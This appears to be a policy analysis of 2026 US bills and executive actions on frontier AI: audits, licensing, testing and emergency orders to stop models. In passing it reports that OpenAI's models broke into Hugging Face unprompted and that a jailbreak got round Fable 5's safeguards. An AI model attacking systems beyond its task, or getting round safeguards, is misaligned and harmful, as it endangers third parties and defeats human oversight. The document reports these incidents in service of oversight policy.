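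Several skeptics of the draft liked the bill better. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in comments collected by Capitol Releases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office publicized Public Knowledge's endorsement in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill displaces state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Dropping the whistleblower provisions also weakens the audits, because auditors who interview engineers depend on their candor.

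The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

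### Two kinds of check

Section 4(c) of the bill would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its published frontier AI framework. This compliance auditor would not need a license but would have to demonstrate competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would describe any material departures from the framework and examine the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had the power to carry it out.

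The framework itself would also have to meet a federal standard, whereas California has no comparable requirement. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year.

For very large developers, Section 5 would add an assessment by a licensed auditor. The auditor would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally.

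| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | Assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who does it | Any competent third party | Federally licensed auditor |
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework? | Are its precautions good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Earliest deadline | One year after enactment | One year after the first license for an auditor able to take clients |
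| Limits the developer may set | Can forbid notes and copies and require review on its premises | Reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |

Unlike a compliance auditor, such as one in Illinois, a licensed auditor could report a company's failure to monitor its tests as a deficiency even if the company's framework never promised monitoring. It would also have a right of access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needed, and would have to disclose in its report any material limit on that access, such as those OpenAI set for investigators after the attack on Hugging Face.

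### One cycle of reports

The U.S. House of Representatives text gives a detailed timetable for section 5:

1. On day 0, the auditor sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report identifies deficiencies and recommends corrections. The lead partner signs it, certifying that it is accurate and that the auditor is qualified and free of conflicts of interest.
2. By day 14, the developer tells the auditor in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
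3. Within seven days of that answer, so by day 21 at the latest, the auditor gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By day 30, the developer files its framework, a summary of the findings and the auditor's opinion with the Under Secretary. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. Within six months of the first report, the auditor submits the next one.

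Simultaneous delivery prevents a company from withholding a bad report. But section 5 does not stop an auditor from showing its client a draft first, so the two could still negotiate the wording.

Because a model can change a good deal in six months, the bill requires auditors to update their reports. If new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, or shows that a recommended correction is no longer enough, the auditor has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the auditor has another seven to give its opinion. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the report. The auditor must also send a supplemental report if it learns that something the developer told the government is no longer true.

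The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an auditor's findings or after a critical safety incident. Under this bill, a loss of control counts as such an incident even if it hurts nobody, so the attack on Hugging Face could have led to an extra assessment.

The most serious finding an auditor can make is that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditor must refer such a finding to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, the shortest of the deadlines. The Secretary may then consider an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model.

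### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The standard auditors would apply is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Gary Marcus had asked senators for a similar test in 2023, modeled on drug approval.

In its simplest form, the test compares expected values. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year, the catastrophe is an engineered disease that kills a million people, and the auditor values each life at $13 million. That value is close to the figures federal agencies use when they weigh the cost of regulations.

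- Loss from the catastrophe: 1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 trillion
- Break-even probability: $20 billion ÷ $13 trillion ≈ 0.15 percent a year, or about 1 in 650

If the auditor estimates the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the model passes easily. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $130 billion and the model fails badly. Nobody has a method that can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities. Drug regulators can count side effects among patients in a trial, but an auditor would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The estimate would probably rely on tests of whether a model gives dangerous help and whether its safeguards block such help.

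The formula would also let the same model pass with a 1 in 65 yearly chance of killing a million people if its benefits were $200 billion. A popular model could therefore be allowed to pose much larger risks than an unpopular one with the same safeguards, even though the people killed in a pandemic might not be customers of either.

The bill also counts risks and benefits differently. It excludes the danger from information that is publicly accessible in similar form outside foundation models, so the auditor counts only the risk that AI adds. It does not specify what to compare benefits against. If a rival's safer model would do nearly all the same work, the benefit of releasing this one is small, but a developer would surely argue for counting all of the model's benefits. Regulations could and should settle this, because the choice could change the auditor's conclusion for almost every model.

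An auditor could apply the standard without putting a number on it. To get a license, an audit firm would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods and how it would keep them current with the technology. The Under Secretary could consult expert panels on particular risks before deciding. In practice, an auditor would probably look for missing or broken safeguards and treat a serious gap as a failure. This is a workable way to supervise a company, similar to how bank examiners criticize a bank's risk management. But it relies heavily on the auditor's judgment, so the auditor's independence matters more than the formula.

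### A license for the auditor and none for the developer

Obernolte, who rejected licenses for frontier models in 2024, would require licenses only for the auditors of the largest developers. A developer could release a model without waiting for the auditor's report, and could release it even if the report was bad.

Licensing auditors instead of models has several advantages. Auditors can pay their staff more than the government does, which eases Senator Blumenthal's worry that companies would outwit an agency short of money and expertise. An understaffed office would delay only the licensing of auditors, rather than every release as it would if it licensed models. Courts should also have fewer objections, since no official approves a model before its release.

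The license is demanding as written, since every element of an auditor's plan must be adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. Given the state of the science, an official might struggle to certify honestly that any auditor qualifies. If the Under Secretary licensed no auditor, developers' duty to hire one would never take effect, but the annual compliance audits would still go ahead.

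One ground for revoking a license gives auditors a strong reason to report any problems they suspect. If a model that an auditor had verified turned out not to meet the standard, the auditor would lose its license unless it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer was to blame for not making them.

### Who picks and pays

As in Illinois, the developer would choose and pay its auditor. Before the 2008 crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid credit-rating agencies in the same way, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could hire another.

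Section 5 does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a harsh report, or limit how long the two may work together. The ban on fees that depend on results appears only in the rules for compliance audits. For licensed auditors, the bill leaves most of the detail to conflict-of-interest regulations, which must require auditors to report their funding sources and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for industry ties. An auditor whose independence was later compromised would lose its license.

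The rules on shareholdings and past employment are serious, but they do little to reduce an auditor's financial dependence on the developers it audits. Suppose five developers qualified as very large, and one auditor worked only for three of them, at $10 million a year each. All its income would come from the industry it was supposed to be independent of, and losing one client would cut its revenue by a third.

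The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments is probably the best safeguard in the July bill. The wording seems to let the Under Secretary send in a different licensed auditor to try to reproduce findings that look too favorable. This requires a second licensed auditor, and an official with the time and knowledge to recognize a doubtful report.

### Immunity for auditors

Licensed auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. People who were seriously injured, or the families of those killed or seriously injured, could sue only if they had clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's willful misconduct caused the harm. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. An auditor that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's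 guidance could not be liable. Victims could not demand documents until the court had ruled on the auditor's request to dismiss the case, so they might have to show misconduct before seeing the evidence of it.

The exception covers only death and serious physical injury. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property, and its auditor had deliberately ignored the weakness that allowed it, the property's owners could not recover anything from the auditor. The bill also forbids auditors from knowingly misrepresenting material facts but sets no fine for doing so. The daily fines of up to $1 million in section 5 apply only to developers.

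Supporters can reasonably answer that nobody would do the audits without protection from liability. An auditor with 50 employees could not survive a claim for billions of dollars, and insurers would have no record of past losses on which to base a premium. The developer could still be sued, and could pay far more than an auditor. Some protection does seem necessary, but Congress could have capped damages or kept liability for recklessness, which would have left auditors with something to lose besides the license.

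### Auditors that do not yet exist

Bramwell's complaint that Illinois had ordered audits from a profession that did not yet exist applies even more strongly to this bill, because judging whether safeguards are adequate takes more skill than checking whether a company followed its own rules. The bill partly addresses this by letting a licensed auditor hire specialists, such as a laboratory that tests models on biology, if the auditor took responsibility for their work and the specialists met the same rules on conflicts and qualifications. The GAO would report each year on how many licensed auditors there were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out.

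The later start for section 5 helps too, at a price. Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2028.

- The rules for licensing auditors would be due in late June 2028.
- If reviewing applications took another six months, the first license would come at the end of that year.
- Very large developers would have until the end of 2029 to hire an auditor.
- The first assessment reports would be due by the middle of 2030.

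That is two and a half years after enactment, long enough for several generations of models. The start date is also a problem, because the year begins when the Under Secretary licenses the first auditor with room for a client, even if there are too few auditors for every very large developer. If only one firm had a license and could handle two clients, the other very large developers would face fines for not hiring an auditor when none was available.

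Fathom, which advocates independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition may be hard to achieve, because five developers could support at most five main auditors. There would probably be fewer, since each would need expensive specialists in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning. More competition might not improve the audits if auditors competed by pleasing developers. Illinois may do more to create an auditing profession, because its compliance audits begin in 2028 and will give firms paid work and experience.

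The bill also provides little for the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong essay, points out that the only basis for the Under Secretary's post is one line in the bill's definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The June draft had given the work to CAISI, which already tests models for the Commerce Department. The new official would have 180 days to finish the rules on frameworks, auditors and what counts as a substantial modification to a model. The Biden administration took more than ten months after its executive order just to propose its quarterly reporting rule.

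### After a bad report

Section 5 requires a company to describe what it has done or will do about an auditor's recommendations, but not to follow them. If an auditor found a company's defenses against theft of its model weights inadequate and recommended a fix that would take three months, the company could answer that it plans only minor changes. The auditor could call those changes inadequate, and the company would still meet its obligations by filing that opinion on time. The Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could sue over a missing report or a refusal of access, but not simply because the precautions were poor.

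Publicity would put some pressure on the company, as would the risk that a later victim would show a jury the auditor's warning. The Under Secretary could also add the missing safeguard to the minimum requirements for all frameworks, but that would take months. Only the Secretary's emergency order could stop the company quickly, and it requires an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore do very little about an inadequate safeguard that did not pose such a risk. A bank regulator, by contrast, spends most of its time on problems at this stage, ordering a bank to repair its controls long before it is about to fail.

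On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under the proposed changes, the government would assign evaluators to developers, officials could issue corrective orders, and an Office of AI Security would administer the law.

Having the government assign auditors is the best answer to the problem of who picks them. An auditor that could not lose a client by being harsh would have much less reason to be lenient, even if the developer still paid. The government would also have to deal with the shortage of auditors, since it would need enough of them to assign. A proper office would address the complaint about the single line in the definitions, if Congress gave it money and staff.

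Corrective orders would change the bill the most. An auditor's recommendation could become an instruction with legal force, so a company with weak defenses against theft could no longer promise minor changes and carry on. The strength of this power would depend especially on what an official would have to prove, whether the order would stay in force during an appeal, and the size of the penalty for ignoring it. The orders would also invite lawsuits that the July bill mostly avoids. A developer told to spend three months rebuilding its security would ask a court whether the auditor had weighed benefits against risks correctly, and the government would have to defend a judgment at least as uncertain as the one it failed to defend in the MetLife case.

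## Bills that would let the government delay or stop a model

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model even after a negative report from a licensed auditor, but another section would let the Commerce Secretary order the developer to stop. Several other bills from 2025 and 2026 would also give federal officials some control over a release. News stories have sometimes misreported a duty to submit a model as a duty to win approval.

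### Mandatory testing under S. 2938

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework called for licenses, introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Energy Department to open a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data, weights and details of how it built the system. A developer that failed to do either could not sell, publish or otherwise give outsiders access to the system. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, whereas the four senators' December 2024 bill had capped the fine at that amount.

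S. 2938 would bar a developer from deploying a model only if the developer had not taken part in the Energy Department's testing program or had not handed over what the department asked for. Testing would end with a report to the developer on the risks, and no clause lets the Energy Secretary refuse a release because of it. If testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the developer could still release it. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria, and that the fine would apply to each day it operated without "government clearance", but the bill contains no safety criteria or clearance requirement.

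The department could probably still delay a release. The bill doesn't define participation or set a deadline for finishing the tests, so the Secretary could argue that a developer who releases a model partway through them has stopped participating. The developer would reply that the program only has to "offer" testing. The Secretary could also keep asking for more material, and the developer would be breaking the law if it released the model before answering.

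The ban on deployment and the program that developers must join would not cover the same period. Under the ban's literal wording, nobody could comply until the program opened, which might take 90 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban has no end date, so developers would then have to take part in a program that no longer existed. Courts would presumably avoid both results, and Congress could fix each problem by adding a sentence.

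The sponsors wanted the program mainly to inform Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, which could include licensing. The Secretary would also have to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. Those options include nationalization, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praised the senators for taking superintelligence that seriously.

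Some of the data might be hard to use because the bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction," which would cover a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three.

Interest in the bill revived after the summer's intrusions by AI models. In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past Election Day, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

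### Early access under Senator Warner's bills

Senator Warner's S. 5061, which defines frontier models by what they can do, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to them at least 21 days before release. The developer would have to provide the weights and all the software needed to run the model. The NSA would then open a secure test environment to companies that run critical infrastructure and to the companies that build their computer systems. A power company, for example, could use the model to find weaknesses in its network and start fixing them before criminals could use the model.

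The NSA could not hold up the release, and the developer could ignore its guidance. King & Spalding notes that release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill does not specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days. The bill also does not specify whether the 21 days start again when the developer changes the model. That could matter more than the length of the wait, because developers update their models often and might have to pause before each update.

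The penalty clause is clumsy. A developer that skips early access owes at least $100,000 for every day the model stays available without the NSA's guidance. If the model stays available, the NSA controls when the fine stops growing, because it decides when to issue the guidance. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $100,000 in less than three minutes, though a court could set a higher fine.

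Before suing, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company that runs the model only on its own servers can do both, but one that has published the weights cannot withdraw them and so would have no way to correct the violation.

Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act would give a Commerce Department board 45 days of access, more than twice as long as the NSA would get. The longer period would be more useful for tests that need outside specialists, but it would also make a company wait longer when its rivals are about to release something better.

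On September 29, Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety legislation without a vote, a request that a single senator can block. Senator Cruz, who was negotiating an AI safety bill of his own, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did pass two of his less contentious bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the Internal Revenue Service.

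### The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on the draft with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They have published no text, and most of what is known comes from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes their account. The draft would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

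The duty of care resembles the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, but the senators were considering enforcing it differently. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they debated letting the Commerce Secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps. Officials would not have to discover a problem on their own, because a company without evidence of its precautions would have to admit that.

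The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. That scope might leave out an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

In early September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the draft was still the most likely route to legislation that year. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner, the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

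### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed power to stop a model in any of these bills. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The section covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue or spending, so the Secretary could stop a model at a lab that has no revenue and has never released anything.

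Suppose the Secretary uses all the time allowed and the company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing. The U.S. House of Representatives text from July 2026 would produce this schedule:

1. On day 0, the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The Secretary must normally warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step, with written reasons, if the danger leaves no time.
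2. By day 3, the Secretary sends the order to four congressional committees.
3. By day 10, the company applies for an expedited hearing. It receives the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. By day 40, the Secretary decides the case.
5. On day 45, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one.
6. A final order issued on day 44 lapses on day 134. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts each time.

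The Secretary could renew the order any number of times, so a model could stay off the market for years. But the Secretary would have to justify the order again at least every three months and lift it once the danger had passed.

A company can shorten the schedule by applying quickly. The provisional order ends seven days after the Secretary's decision, so if the company applied on day 2 and the Secretary decided on day 20, the order would lapse on day 27. The company has good reason to hurry because no court may review a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution.

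Until an independent judge reviews the order, the Secretary both brings the case and decides it. The hearing officer works for the Secretary, and federal contracting rules use "adequate evidence" to mean enough for a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. A company could therefore lose more than six weeks of sales to a mistaken order before a judge reviewed it. The alternative is to let a judge suspend the order on day 1, when the government may have little more than an alarming test result. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, a period without a judge seems defensible as long as it is short.

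After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The same court applied that standard when it overturned MetLife's designation, partly because the Financial Stability Oversight Council had departed from its own guidance.

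The MetLife precedent and section 8 together give the Secretary a reason not to publish methods for judging these risks. If the Secretary has published methods, section 8 requires a technical assessment that applies them before any final order. A Secretary who has published none doesn't need an assessment and has no guidance to depart from. Companies would then have less warning of what might trigger an order, and the public would have less reason to trust one. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring publication.

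The trigger, an "imminent" catastrophic risk, is defined more loosely than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, and it is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, a risk that exists now qualifies even if the disaster is not close. A company would surely argue that Congress wouldn't have added the word "imminent" if it covered distant disasters.

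The summer's attack on Hugging Face would probably have been enough for a provisional order. It hurt nobody, but the Secretary could have reasoned that models that broke into one company unprompted might next attack a hospital or a bank. A final order would have been harder to defend, especially once OpenAI had sealed the test environment.

The Secretary could also have restricted the models without banning them, because the Secretary may limit a restriction to particular users, purposes or safeguards. For example, the Secretary could have prohibited OpenAI from testing its models' hacking ability with safety filters off unless the company monitored the tests continuously. The December 2024 bill by Romney and his colleagues did not allow such partial restrictions.

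To prevent evasion, the bill would also extend an order to modified versions of the model and to later models that a developer trains largely on its outputs. The order would bind the company's successors, its affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and helps to break it, such as a cloud provider that continues to host the model. It wouldn't bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded published weights and was acting alone.

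Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, one violation could cost almost a fifth of each day's revenue. Anyone who willfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the only way any federal agency or official, including the President, could restrict a frontier developer's work because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This would apply to any action based "in whole or in substantial part" on that risk. Such an action taken outside Section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the Washington court to block it.

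The clause would replace improvised restrictions, such as the Commerce Department's June 2026 export control directive against Anthropic, with a procedure with deadlines, written reasons and a judge. Developers would gain the most. They would accept the government's power to stop their models in return for knowing how it would use that power.

But the clause depends on the reason officials give. If the Commerce Department restricted a model because foreign spies might obtain it, and said nothing about imminent catastrophe, section 8 might not apply. Because officials who feared a disaster within days would have to follow section 8, while those with a vaguer worry could use any other law available to them, some would be tempted to understate the danger. The words "in substantial part" let a court consider whether officials had reasons they didn't state, but courts are often reluctant to do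 so on national security matters.

A president might also argue that Congress cannot take away powers that come directly from the Constitution, for example during an attack on the country. The clause would be strongest against agencies, whose powers come from Congress.

Section 8 also provides that no other law authorizes such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. If Congress later gave another department an emergency power but omitted the reference, a developer would argue that the new power was void. Courts would probably enforce a clear later statute anyway, but drafters could avoid the dispute by including the reference.

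### Whether a developer could obey

Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, released the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced their bill. According to Lieu's office, Lieu and Moran's bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which they would need to carry out an order to stop a model. They would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Fuller records would have helped the outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack.

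The "kill switch" bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that the government could also restrict a model without shutting it down. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department much the same emergency power, so Congress would have to choose between the two proposals or say how they fit together.

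The intrusion at Hugging Face seems to have given Lieu the specific harm he was looking for in 2024.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would let states adopt stricter rules. Sen. Mark Warner's July package included an unrelated bill, also called the SAFE AI Act, which his office describes as a response to AI-generated sexual abuse images (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

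A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed within two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge it stronger than the competing bills. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 also includes testing, but it has no standard that models must pass and no official who could act on a failure.

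The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require a company to set and keep to limits on how quickly its models' abilities grow, or on what it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors without people directing the work. Limits on inputs such as computing power seem enforceable, because evaluators inside the company could measure them. Limits on growth in ability would be much harder to apply, because the company and CAISI would first have to agree on how to measure ability.

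Evaluators inside the company would have access close to what Federal Reserve examiners have at a large bank. Most of the rules would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, but the Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately. Until the other rules took effect, the government could stop a model but would have no evaluators inside the company to warn it when to do so.

Senator Adam Schiff of California went further with the MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The four senators had dropped that requirement in December 2024. Private auditors would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

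An understaffed office would miss dangerous models under the FRONTIER Act and delay safe ones under the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act risks both problems because the government would do its own testing, which would take many more evaluators than the other bills require.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the other bills will expire if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027. The table compares the main ones.

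| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Release by a developer that has not taken part in testing or handed over materials | Energy Department runs the tests; no power to fail a model | None for finishing tests | No special procedure | Not enacted; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Warner's bills | Planned release | Under S. 5061, the developer, after NSA advice | 21 days' access for the NSA (S. 5061); 45 days for a Commerce board (AI Risk Management and Security Act) | S. 5061 has no refusal to appeal; seven days to correct a violation | Not enacted; Cruz objected on the Senate floor in September |
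| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | Model that the government judges unsafe | Federal government; extent of its power unsettled | Unsettled | Federal court | No published text; talks had stalled by late September |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days for a provisional order; renewable 90-day final orders | Hearing, then the federal district court in Washington | In House committee; Trahan has revised the bill |
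| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Emergency power almost at once; most other rules after 18 months | Sponsors promise due process | Discussion draft |

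## Federal review without a licensing law

Congress had passed none of those bills by December 2026, but the Trump administration had influenced when the public could use two companies' newest models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic took both off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials relied on export law, requests that were hard to refuse, and later a voluntary program whose rules they kept secret.

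### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The order gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review program with AI developers. Under section 3, published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the program would work like this:

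1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

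The order has no compute, revenue or spending test, so it could cover a small company's model. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. A developer can count its training operations in advance, but it cannot run a classified test on its own model, so it has to ask whether the order covers it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that either a published number or a classified assessment could trigger review, if officials also consider other dangerous capabilities, later changes to the model and how the developer releases it.

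The 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long only trusted partners may have a model, so a developer and the government could agree to keep it from everyone else indefinitely. The essay cites a law firm that advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves to be chosen.

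An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for testing instead of 30, which Trump rejected because he feared it would slow innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order does not explain what happens if the tests are unfinished after 30 days, or if officials and the developer disagree about the results. The agencies may struggle to finish on time. The Brennan Center notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury, which appeared to be in charge, knew about threats to banks but had little expertise in AI.

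Participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power agencies already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also denies companies any right to sue to enforce the order, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had kept its model for 40 days.

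### Anthropic withdraws two models

The Commerce Department used its export powers ten days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive received at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 suspended access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from its other users, so it turned both models off for everyone.

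The letter did not explain the security concern, and officials gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The original report apparently came from Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

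Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and a small flaw in a very capable model's safeguards can matter more than the first demonstration suggests. But the government published nothing that would let outsiders check how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no one can make a model that resists every jailbreak.

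*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the department had lifted them, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. Access began to return on July 1. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had to negotiate privately with the White House, and that Fable came back with stricter safeguards that more often passed requests to a weaker model.

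### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off the market, and it showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI also said publicly that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE.

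On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The limited release had lasted 12 days. No law or published order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government force its closest competitor to withdraw two products.

### The unpublished framework

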